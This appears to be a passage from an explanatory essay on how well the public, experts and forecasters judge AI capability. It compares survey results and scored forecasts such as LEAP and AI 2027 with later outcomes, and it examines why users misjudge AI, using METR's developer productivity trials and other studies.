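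Use has grown a lot since then. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, found that about half used chatbots and about a quarter used them daily. Tech Newsday's *Americans are using AI chatbots more than ever, but most remain skeptical* (2026) reports a rise from 33% to 49% in two years, though Pew changed the wording of its question in between. The article also wrongly says that a quarter of users, rather than a quarter of adults, use chatbots daily. The correct figure for users is about half, so the article makes chatbot use seem much less habitual than it is.

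Three in ten adults told Pew that chatbots helped their productivity, and 5% said that chatbots hurt it. Half of adults don't use chatbots, so roughly six in ten users must find that they help. These users have direct experience, but their answers are weak evidence of what chatbots can do, because a chatbot that only rewrites awkward emails can help someone every day.

*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) reports a representative survey of 1,503 Americans in May 2025, in which 70% said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. They were right, since every current model does. But "at least sometimes" could describe a tool that gets one answer in a thousand wrong or one that gets a third of them wrong, and those tools would suit very different jobs. The figure also doesn't show whether people think AI makes more mistakes than a human would.

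### Hopes and fears are a separate matter

The widest differences between the public and experts concern AI's effects. In Pew Research Center's 2024 surveys, 56% of experts and 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. Three-quarters of the experts thought AI was more likely to benefit than harm them personally, compared with a quarter of the public. The public was more likely to expect AI to lead to fewer jobs (64%, compared with 39% of experts).

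Fear of AI often assumes that AI is capable, since a program that can't do your job is unlikely to take it, so the public's gloom doesn't necessarily mean that people think AI is overhyped. Answers about particular occupations show that beliefs about AI's abilities are only loosely related to expectations of job losses. Experts were far more likely than the public to think that AI drives better than a professional, and also far more likely to expect fewer jobs for truck drivers, by 62% to 33%. Experts also had more faith than the public in AI's diagnoses, yet only 18% of them expected fewer jobs for doctors, compared with 28% of the public. The experts' answers are quite consistent, because a doctor does much more than diagnose.

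Greater use hasn't made Americans more hopeful about AI. In February 2026, 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society and 16% expected a positive one. Gottfried and colleagues found that adults under 30 were more likely than older people to expect a negative effect, even though they use chatbots more. This counts against the idea that people dislike AI only because they haven't tried it.

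Experts are not uniformly hopeful either. In Loakman and Lin's survey, 46% of practitioners judged AI's current effect on society to be negative, and only a third were favourable about the long term, compared with 56% in Pew's sample. Among the public in Loakman and Lin's survey, 83% judged the current effect to be negative.

### Which AI, and which experts?

People who answer a survey question about what AI can do may be thinking of a free chatbot, a film or a model they have only read about. Gottfried and colleagues asked Americans which technology first came to mind when they thought of AI. About three in ten named chatbots, and about one in ten named robots or science fiction, including "The Terminator". 44% of adults used ChatGPT, while one in ten or fewer used Claude.

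Experts seem to use the word "AI" more broadly than the public does. In 2024, 79% of experts believed that people in the US interacted with AI several times a day or more, but 27% of US adults said they did so themselves. The experts were presumably counting software that orders social media posts or flags suspicious card payments, which most people don't think of as AI. The same difference may affect the eight-job results, because banks used automated credit scoring long before ChatGPT existed.

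The answers also go out of date quickly. Pew asked its questions about jobs months before the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which later models have far surpassed on METR's time horizons. The 26% figure for medical diagnosis therefore reflects opinions about much weaker systems than today's. Publication adds to the delay, and the survey on mistakes appeared about sixteen months after people answered it. Opinions may have changed a great deal since 2024 or hardly at all, and the newer questions don't show which because they are about use and effects.

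Pollsters also define "expert" loosely. For Pew's report, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) drew their experts from the authors and presenters at 21 conferences, which covered business, policy and ethics as well as technical research. They caution that the results represent only the experts who replied. The balance of men and women among them affected the overall result, because 63% of the men but only 36% of the women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country. With equal numbers of each, the overall figure would have been about 50% instead of 56%.

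Dreksler and colleagues surveyed a more technical group, people who had published at leading machine-learning venues in 2022, but only 6.2% of those who received the invitation took part. The invitation didn't reveal the exact topic, which makes it less likely that enthusiasts for machine consciousness were overrepresented. Loakman and Lin let practitioners identify themselves and kept those who rated their general and technical knowledge of AI at 3 or more out of 5.

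None of these surveys required experts to have tested a current model. A researcher who works on weather forecasting or fairness in hiring counts as an expert, but may know less about what the latest Claude can do with a large software project than a programmer who uses it every day. Dreksler and colleagues suggest surveying the researchers who build the most advanced systems. They would know the models far better, but many would be describing their employer's product.

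## Whose forecasts of AI progress came closest?

Forecasts of AI progress that give a date and a measurable outcome are easier to check than opinion surveys. Several groups have made such forecasts since 2022, and enough of the dates have passed to compare their accuracy.

### How to score a forecast

Tournaments often grade yes-or-no forecasts with the Brier score. If a forecaster gives an event probability p, the score is (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't, so lower is better. A 20% forecast of something that happens scores 0.8², or 0.64, while a 60% forecast of the same event scores 0.4², or 0.16. Answering 50% to every question scores 0.25.

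Exaggerating your confidence worsens your expected score under this rule. If you believe an event has a 70% chance and say so, your expected score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Saying 95% to sound decisive raises it to about 0.27.

One question is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, because events that deserve a 20% forecast still happen a fifth of the time. A fair test also has to include events that people expected but that didn't happen. If every event on the list happened, whoever gave the highest probabilities wins, however reckless their forecasts were.

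### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 domain experts and superforecasters in 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT. Superforecasters are people with a proven record of accuracy in scored tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the results AI later achieved.

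| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If we treat each row as a yes-or-no event, the superforecasters' average Brier score is about 0.82 and the experts' is about 0.58. Both groups would have done far better by answering 50% every time. Both badly underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more, despite having the best general forecasting records.

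Superforecasters came closer than experts on the climate questions. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was, and the experts were again further off. Experts seem to have expected more of the technology in their own field than superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate.

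The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from chance. A comparison group of educated members of the public did much worse, scoring at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament's participants.

Individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one that predicted no change and another that extended the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. Still, anyone who claims special insight into AI should at least be able to do better than extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation, but the median still didn't beat the trend rule.

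The organisers had also hoped to learn whose views on long-term catastrophe to trust. They found almost no correlation between short-run accuracy on these 38 questions and beliefs about the risks by 2100, so the scores don't favour either side of that debate.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute began a second project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys the same people repeatedly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts, including highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy researchers. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

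The first survey included forecasts for FrontierMath, a benchmark of problems that can take expert mathematicians hours or days. The best score was then 19%. For the end of 2025, the median expert predicted 31% and the median member of the public 27%, but the result was 40.7%. The typical expert had given a one-in-four chance of a score above 41.3%, so the result was just inside the experts' range. It was well above the public's range, which had an upper quartile of 35%.

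The experts did worse on programming. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best model to score 14% on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% within weeks of the survey closing, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The jump looks smaller given the details in a reader's comment under that article. The test set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Earlier models had solved three between them, though no single model had solved more than one.

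The institute had to correct its description of the panel's most quoted number. Murphy and colleagues first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance that by 2030 the world would look most like a "rapid" scenario, in which AI could, among other things, write a prize-worthy novel and run a publishing company. But the survey had asked what share of the panel would choose each of three scenarios in December 2030. An expert could therefore answer 23% for "rapid" while being certain that another scenario would get more votes. After readers pointed this out, the institute changed the wording to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose "rapid".

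In a February 2026 summary, the institute called superforecasters the "most bullish group" on automated forecasting. Their median prediction was that AI would beat superforecasters' score on the ForecastBench benchmark by 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objected that many of them thought such a win would mean little, because the benchmark has many questions on weather, sport and finance and gives AI systems repeated attempts. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the dispute, but it was quoting the institute's full report.

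The Forecasting Research Institute published the panel's timelines in June 2026 in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Panellists predicted the year in which most of them would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The survey defined AGI as a system that beats a 90th-percentile professional on nearly all desk work, for at most five times the cost of human labour. The median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

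Those dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median panellist thought 80% likely. Without that condition, AGI becomes an even bet later, when the conditional probability reaches 62.5% (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5). The experts' conditional probability was 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so linear interpolation puts the even bet at around 2057.

The same survey asked about METR's time horizons, this time at 80% reliability. The longest such horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. The median forecasts for the end of 2026 were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On May 8, with the survey still open, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 3 hours 6 minutes. That was already above the public's forecast and less than half an hour below the other two, with more than seven months left in the year. Superforecasters expected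 an eight-hour horizon at the same reliability in 2028, experts in 2030 and the public in 2037.

Superforecasters had been more cautious than the experts in 2022, but on this measure they now expected faster progress. They had also raised their forecasts more since 2025. On a ten-point scale of a technology's importance to society, their average forecast for AI in 2040 rose by 0.39 points in nine months, compared with 0.20 for experts and 0.07 for the public.

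### A Millennium Prize problem

The Millennium Prize problems are seven mathematics problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. Six were still unsolved in 2025. Between August 18 and September 15 of that year, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public, as part of its LEAP survey, how likely AI was to solve one or substantially help to solve one by various dates. Its report, *Wave 2* (2025), gives the experts' median forecasts as 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, and describes the other groups' forecasts as largely similar. The experts' and superforecasters' forecasts for 2030 differed by 0.1 percentage points.

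On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem that about 10,000 AI agents had found, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude, which the newsletter Understanding AI covered in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). Both proofs came in a form that a computer can check.

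Scored against what AI actually did, the experts' figures get 0.81 for 2027, 0.64 for 2030 and 0.16 for 2040. Lower scores are better, and only the 2040 figure does better than a coin flip.

The official result may differ because LEAP will resolve the question "yes" only if the Clay Institute reports a solution. The institute requires publication, general acceptance among mathematicians and a wait of at least two years. Dan Mayland, who is also one of LEAP's researchers, gave only 2% for 2027 because of that wait, as he explains in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. He gave 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. If the 2027 question officially resolves "no", his 2% will get an almost perfect score of 0.0004, but it would score 0.96 as a forecast of when AI would produce a proof.

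Some of the panel's low numbers therefore reflected the prize rules rather than doubts about AI. But the written reasons show that many of the doubts were real. One mathematician wrote that current AI seemed unable to do "this sort of creative mathematical work at all", and others thought a Millennium problem would need an entirely new kind of system.

Many of the panellists with high forecasts cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the problems and might do so within a year and a half. Mayland asked himself whether this statement was hype, then gave it more weight than any other evidence. Hassabis was wrong about which company would solve the problem, but his date was off by only a couple of months. Outsiders had little reason to believe him at the time, but the panellists who ignored him made less accurate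 forecasts.

Forecasters elsewhere did not expect faster progress. Before the proofs, *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), a question on the public forecasting site Metaculus, had a median forecast of December 2035 and a 26.5% chance of a solution before 2030. Only 17 people had answered, and their question was stricter because it required the AI to work independently and the solution to be published in a peer-reviewed journal.

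### People who expected fast progress

At the start of 2025 the AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends, recruited 421 forecasters through its newsletter and social media. Most were early in their careers. Half expected machines to do every task better than human workers by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction. This survey is about as close as anyone has come to scoring the forecasts of AI enthusiasts and worriers. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the group's median forecasts with the results.

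| Measure | Level at the time | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
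| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

These forecasts were much more accurate on benchmarks than those in the 2022 tournament. They also beat LEAP's on FrontierMath, even though LEAP's experts made their forecasts months later, perhaps partly because LEAP gave its panel a lower baseline of 19%. The task was easier than in 2022, because these forecasters looked only a year ahead and knew that models had recently begun to improve faster.

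The forecasters did less well on questions that weren't about benchmarks. They expected public concern to rise far more than it did, and they underestimated the companies' revenue by almost half. Some of the revenue error came from an out-of-date starting figure, but revenue also grew nearly fivefold in a year, while many of them had assumed it would double or triple. The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. Three of those questions had been resolved, all as "yes". The median forecasts of 60%, 65% and 30% give an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% each time.

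People who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later. Someone can predict next year's test scores well and still be wrong about how much those scores matter.

*AI 2027* is a much bolder forecast from the same part of the AI world. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published it in April 2025 as a month-by-month story. In the story, AI takes over programming at a fictional American company, then takes over AI research in 2027, and systems far beyond human ability soon follow. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) compared the scenario with events up to the middle of 2026 and judged that real progress was roughly 70–90% as fast. At 75%, a development that the scenario places 12 months ahead would take 16 months.

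The scenario's section on early 2026, titled "Coding Automation", held up well. It was also roughly right that Chinese models would be about six months behind the best American ones. The account of mid-2026 was poor. China had not merged its AI projects into a national effort, and the leading American companies were less secure than the scenario described. The largest error concerned public attention, which the scenario predicted would grow much faster than the survey chosen to measure it showed. AI was also speeding up research at the companies by less than predicted.

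The 70–90% figure is the AI Futures Project's assessment of its own forecast, and it depends on which measures the project includes and how it combines them. No one can calculate a Brier score for the scenario because it gives no probabilities. Even so, it has predicted the speed of progress better than most of the expert medians above, although many readers took it for science fiction in 2025. Its most alarming chapters are set in 2027 and later, so they can't be checked yet.

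### Timelines that lengthened, then shortened

Most arguments about AGI concern dates that are still in the future, but people can track how often forecasters change their minds. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026*, Wiblin (2026) follows these changes from the viewpoint of a podcast host who interviews many of the forecasters.

AI timelines lengthened during 2025. The new reasoning models' gains carried over to other kinds of work less than people had hoped, agents were too unreliable to use, and the public regarded GPT-5 as a flop. In October the programmer Andrej Karpathy called agents "slop" and expected them to need another decade. Two months later, after trying newer ones, he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer.

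The main cause of the reversal was that programmers could hand over sizeable projects to Claude Opus 4.5. In 2026 AI companies' revenue also rose faster than almost anyone had predicted, and Anthropic reported that AI was speeding up the company's work. Wiblin had worried that longer tasks would make AI more expensive than people, until an analysis of METR's data put its cost at a steady 3% or so of what a human would cost. But models still struggled to run a shop or a café. On balance, Wiblin moved his AGI forecast about a year earlier, and thought this was typical of people who follow the subject closely.

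Epoch's capabilities index rose at its faster, post-2024 rate throughout the months of pessimism, and GPT-5 was on the existing trend. The longer timelines of late 2025 were therefore due more to disappointment with products than to any slowdown in measured ability.

AI progress was still surprising careful observers in the summer of 2026. In July, Wiblin said that AI had achieved less in mathematics than one might expect, and that a predicted renaissance had not arrived, "at least not yet". OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came out nine weeks later.

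The AI Futures Project changed its dates less, bringing them forward slightly in its update. The update focuses on the "automated coder", the point at which a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for code. Kokotajlo's methods gave dates between mid-2027 and early 2028. Halstead gave a 60% chance of reaching that point by January 2030, after deciding that the group's model was too confident. These forecasts differ from LEAP's 2050 less than the dates suggest, because automating programming requires much less of AI than outperforming professionals in every desk job.

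Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who works for the US government, wrote in March 2026 that existing trends were consistent with transformative AI in one to four years. He meant that forecasters no longer had strong quantitative evidence that it was further off, not that he expected it by then. Wiblin agrees, but still considers the mid-2030s possible, partly because nobody knows how much training on checkable tasks improves performance on messy ones.

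### Do evaluators forecast better?

Nobody has scored specialist evaluators as a group. LEAP sorts its experts into computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers, with no separate category for evaluators. Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between these groups, few of them statistically significant.

Ajeya Cotra came third of the 421 people in the AI Digest survey. She joined METR after that, so her result isn't evidence that working as an evaluator improves forecasts.

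METR offered its graph as a measurement rather than a prediction, but many people used it as a forecast, and those who extrapolated its original trend expected too little progress. At the original rate, doubling every seven months, the longest 50% time horizon would have grown from 50 minutes in March 2025 to 3 hours 20 minutes in May 2026, when METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's at 16 hours or more. Doubling every four months, the rate Wiblin cites for the period since mid-2024, would have brought it to a little over nine hours, which is within METR's wide interval for that model.

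Evaluators may do more for forecasting by supplying the data. The AI Digest's forecasters were most accurate on benchmarks, where they could extend a published series of scores, and less accurate on revenue, risk ratings and public opinion, where they had little data.

Company leaders have no scored record of forecasting AI progress. Several have predicted that human-level or superhuman AI will arrive between 2026 and 2029, but usually without giving a probability or an agreed test, so there may be no way to score these predictions even after 2029.

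## Why do users of AI disagree about how capable it is?

Users disagree about how capable existing AI systems are, just as forecasters disagree about future ones. In April 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI and former head of AI at Tesla, described on X "a growing gap in understanding of AI capability", as quoted in Axios' *The three realities of AI*. He attributed the gap to people having used different products for different kinds of work.

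### Free chatbots and paid agents

According to Karpathy, many people tried the free version of ChatGPT in 2025 and based their opinion of AI on it. They laugh at its mistakes, such as those in videos where its voice mode fumbles the question of whether to walk or drive to a car wash. Other people pay for coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code and use them professionally for programming, mathematics or research. Both groups accurately describe what they saw, but the second group has watched an agent spend an hour reorganising an entire code base, and it takes AI much more seriously.

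Karpathy thinks that paying $200 a month for the best model would not change a doubter's mind if they used it only for searches, emails and advice. Progress has been most dramatic in technical work, partly because machines can check the results and partly because AI companies concentrate on it, since business customers pay the most for it.

Karpathy is a good example of the second group. Ma (2026), in *OpenAI cofounder says he hasn’t written a line of code in months*, reports that Karpathy used to write about 80% of his code and leave the rest to an agent. In December 2025, two months after calling agents "slop", he noticed the proportions had reversed. By March he was describing a "state of psychosis" about what might be possible, and said he felt extremely nervous when he was not at the forefront. Someone who directs agents for 16 hours a day knows much more about what they can do than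 about what an ordinary customer gets from them.

Few people use AI this way. In July 2026, Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots* reported that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users and more than 50 million paying subscribers, or about one subscriber for every 18 users. The subscriber count leaves out people who pay Anthropic or Google instead, but includes many who never run a coding agent. Americans' most common use of chatbots is looking things up, a task on which mediocre and excellent models often give the same answer.

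Even subscribers don't have access to every model. GPT-5.6 Sol was at first available only to selected organisations, and Anthropic restricted its more powerful Mythos models to a few trusted organisations.

In April, Axios divided people into power users, doubters and resisters. The doubters and power users roughly match Karpathy's two groups. The resisters understand AI, think they know where it is heading and want no part of it. They may agree with the power users about what AI can do, so counting them as sceptics about its abilities would be a mistake.

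Axios also cites Anthropic's finding that experienced users attempt harder tasks and succeed more often. Practice probably helps, but people whose work didn't suit AI are also likely to have given up early, which would leave the more successful users in the experienced group.

### Why checkable work improves faster

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and the training process makes the steps that led to high scores more likely. For a mathematics problem x with a known answer, the reward for a response y can be very simple:

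r(x, y) = 1 if the final answer in y matches the known answer, and 0 if it doesn't.

A computer can apply this rule millions of times at almost no cost.

Willison (2025) quotes a post in which Karpathy says an AI can practise a task only if it can restart from the same position, make a great many attempts and get a reward for each. Programming meets these conditions well because a computer can restore the original files and rerun the tests after every attempt. Karpathy's review of 2025, which Willison also quotes, describes training on automatically checked rewards as a major new stage in building language models.

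In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei proposes that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. A task is easiest to verify when people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely tracks quality, and solutions can be ranked. Diet advice does badly on these criteria. Anyone can suggest eating only bison and broccoli, but it would take years to find out whether the diet is any good.

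"Law" is too strong a word for Wei's claim. The main evidence for it is that most AI benchmarks have been easy to check and that models have solved most of them. But researchers choose benchmarks partly because they are easy to check, so models' success on them can't show how models do on tasks that are harder to check.

In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested the idea more directly. They trained copies of one small model on 5,000 prompts each, using the same procedure but different prompts and rewards. They rewarded some copies for correct answers and others according to scores from a reward model, a second AI model trained to predict which responses people prefer.

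| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% |
| Mathematics problems, checked answers | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% |
| Chat prompts, reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% |

Training with checked answers improved conversation much less than training with the reward model did, as Karpathy's account would predict. Another model, trained on 46 times as many checkable questions, scored only 30.3% on the same conversation test. But the reward model improved mathematics and programming almost as much as checked answers did, even though it had no access to correct answers. Checked answers had a modest advantage on the hardest competition problems (14.3% against 11.7%).

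Companies' choices about what to work on may therefore explain more of the gap than Karpathy's emphasis on checking suggests. The experiment is too small to settle this, since each run took about three hours on one machine, and another model assigned the conversation scores. The gap could also narrow. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) describes an attempt to train a reward that recognises expert writing, because models trained without a reliable check tend to produce fluent but poor text.

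### Developers who felt faster

A randomised trial that METR ran from February to June 2025 suggests that programmers who use the strongest AI tools can be badly wrong about how much AI helps them. If Karpathy is right, these programmers should be the best judges of AI.

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided, for each task, whether the developer could use AI. When allowed to, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

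Developers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed the cut had been 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. For a job that would take an hour without AI, they expected to need about 46 minutes, believed afterwards that they had needed 48, and actually needed 71.

Outside experts made less accurate predictions. The researchers gave 34 economists and 54 machine-learning specialists a detailed description of the study and offered them money for accurate predictions. On average, the economists predicted a 39% reduction in time and the machine-learning specialists 38%.

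The developers were reasonably good at estimating how long one task would take relative to another, but they misjudged AI's effect on how long tasks took. The correlation between their forecasts and the actual times was about 0.6, both with and without AI.

In screen recordings, developers using AI spent less of their time writing code and searching for information, but more of it writing prompts, waiting, reviewing output and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code, and the models lacked the developers' knowledge of unwritten conventions. Some developers said that working with AI took less effort, which might be why slower work felt faster, although the researchers found the evidence for this unclear.

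The trial tested programmers who knew their code unusually well, using models that later ones have far surpassed. Even for this group, the size of the slowdown was uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39% more time. Citing the trial as proof that AI slows programmers down today is the same mistake as judging AI by last year's free chatbot. The trial is still good evidence that experienced people can misjudge AI's effect on their own speed by almost 40 percentage points.

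### A trial that developers no longer wanted to join

METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The results, which METR (2026) published in February, suggested that AI sped developers up. Ten developers from the original trial took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the 47 new developers took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference to either group.

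By then, many developers didn't want to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made it easier to decline. Other developers ran several agents at once, which made it hard to measure the time spent on each task.

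An experiment can miss most of the speedup from AI if developers leave out even a few tasks. For example, a developer might have nine two-hour tasks that AI shortens by 5% and one 20-hour task that it shortens to two hours. AI cuts the total time for all ten from 38 hours to 19.1, or by about half. If the developer leaves out the long task, the measured saving is 5%.

METR thinks its estimate is probably too low and that developers were likely faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before. But it calls the data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) is less cautious and says that newer models appear to cause "material acceleration". This claim is probably right, though it depends heavily on interviews and on assumptions about the missing tasks. A developer who turns down $50 an hour rather than work without AI must benefit from it, but the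 benefit could be easier work as well as faster work.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a reanalysis, estimated a speedup of 6% overall, 25% for the developer who gained the most, and 12% on tasks where developers had predicted a large benefit. Developers therefore seem to have some idea of where AI helps them, even if they misjudge how much. Tasks that developers never submitted are missing from the data, so no reanalysis can include them.

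METR (2026) used a different method and got a much higher figure. It examined records of seven of its technical staff using Claude Code in January and estimated that the tool made the tasks they used it for about 1.5 to 13 times faster. METR treats this as a soft upper limit on the real benefit, because doing selected tasks ten times faster doesn't make someone ten times as productive.

### More use, same illusion

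In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. One reason for the difference is that AI makes it easy to build things that weren't worth the effort before, such as an interactive dashboard for data that a researcher could have read in a table.

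METR's staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could see public work by only two, and concluded that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the survey can't represent technical workers in general. AI companies' surveys of their own staff also depend on people's estimates of what they would have done without AI.

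AI can speed up individual programmers without speeding up their team. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly cites an analysis by CircleCI, a company that runs automated tests on new code for thousands of software teams. Overall testing activity rose by 59%, but for the median team, activity on the main version of the software fell by 7%. Programmers seem to be writing more code than their teams can test, repair and release.

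The same illusion appears in tasks that take a minute or two. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,691 people on tasks such as adding two numbers or naming Olympic medallists. People expected a chatbot to save them 55.7 seconds per task, but the average saving was 7.5 seconds, which was not statistically significant. They predicted their times without AI well, but with AI they expected to need 43 seconds and took 86. They spent more than half of that time writing the prompt. On the easier tasks, AI made them about ten seconds slower.

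Practice didn't correct the error. Participants who had to use AI for their first two tasks chose it for 44.5% of the later ones, compared with 27.7% for those who had started without it, and they believed more strongly that it saved time. Two tasks is little practice, so months of use might still correct it. But people would first have to notice the error, and in an ordinary working day they don't find out how long the same job would have taken without AI.

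### Judging a model by a few answers

Nobody can try a model on everything, so users see a few answers and guess how it will do on other questions. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) collected 18,972 examples of this guessing. Participants estimated the chance that a model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. For most random pairs of questions, they left it unchanged. When they did revise it, wrong answers tended to affect them more than right ones.

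Vafa and colleagues used these data to simulate how people would choose questions for eight models. GPT-4 best matched people's expectations when users were willing to rely on an answer with a 50% chance of being right, but it ranked last, behind much weaker models, when they wanted 99% confidence. Its successes led people to trust it on questions it got wrong. The differences at 99% were tiny and the models are now old, but the result shows how people can make worse decisions with a better model.

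People make these errors partly because they expect tasks that are hard for people to be hard for AI too. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, gave ChatGPT 3.5 414 school mathematics problems. It got 82% right, and people got 67%, but it did no better on the problems people found easy than on the ones they found hard. Participants had predicted that it would do better on the easy ones.

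This can make people underrate AI as well as overrate it. If a colleague couldn't count the letters in a word, you would reasonably doubt their ability to do anything harder. The same failure in a language model reveals much less about its other abilities, so the car-wash videos are poor evidence about coding agents. A brilliant piece of code is equally poor evidence that the model gives sensible advice.

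In another of their experiments, Dreyfuss and Raux had participants assign 60 problems to either a human or an AI and see whether each choice succeeded. The AI solved 66% of both the easy and the hard problems, while humans solved 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones, so the best policy was to use the AI only for hard problems. When the AI had a name and a chatty manner, 34% of participants ended up choosing it for everything, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a plain "black box".

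*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) similarly found that participants expected an AI's different abilities to rise and fall together, even after seeing evidence that they didn't.

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) describes this unevenness mathematically. An AI model's knowledge is like a bridge whose pylons are questions it can answer correctly. Between pylons, the model estimates from the nearest ones. At a distance a from one pylon and b from the next, its expected squared error is ab/(a + b), which is 0.5 in the middle of a 2-metre span and 2 in the middle of an 8-metre span.

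If a bridge alternates between spans of 2 and 8 metres, the average span is 5 metres. But a person walking across covers 80% of the distance on the 8-metre spans, so the average span weighted by distance is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Doubling the number of pylons halves every span, but the walker still covers 80% of the distance on the longer ones. Gans offers this as a reason surprising failures continue while benchmark scores rise.

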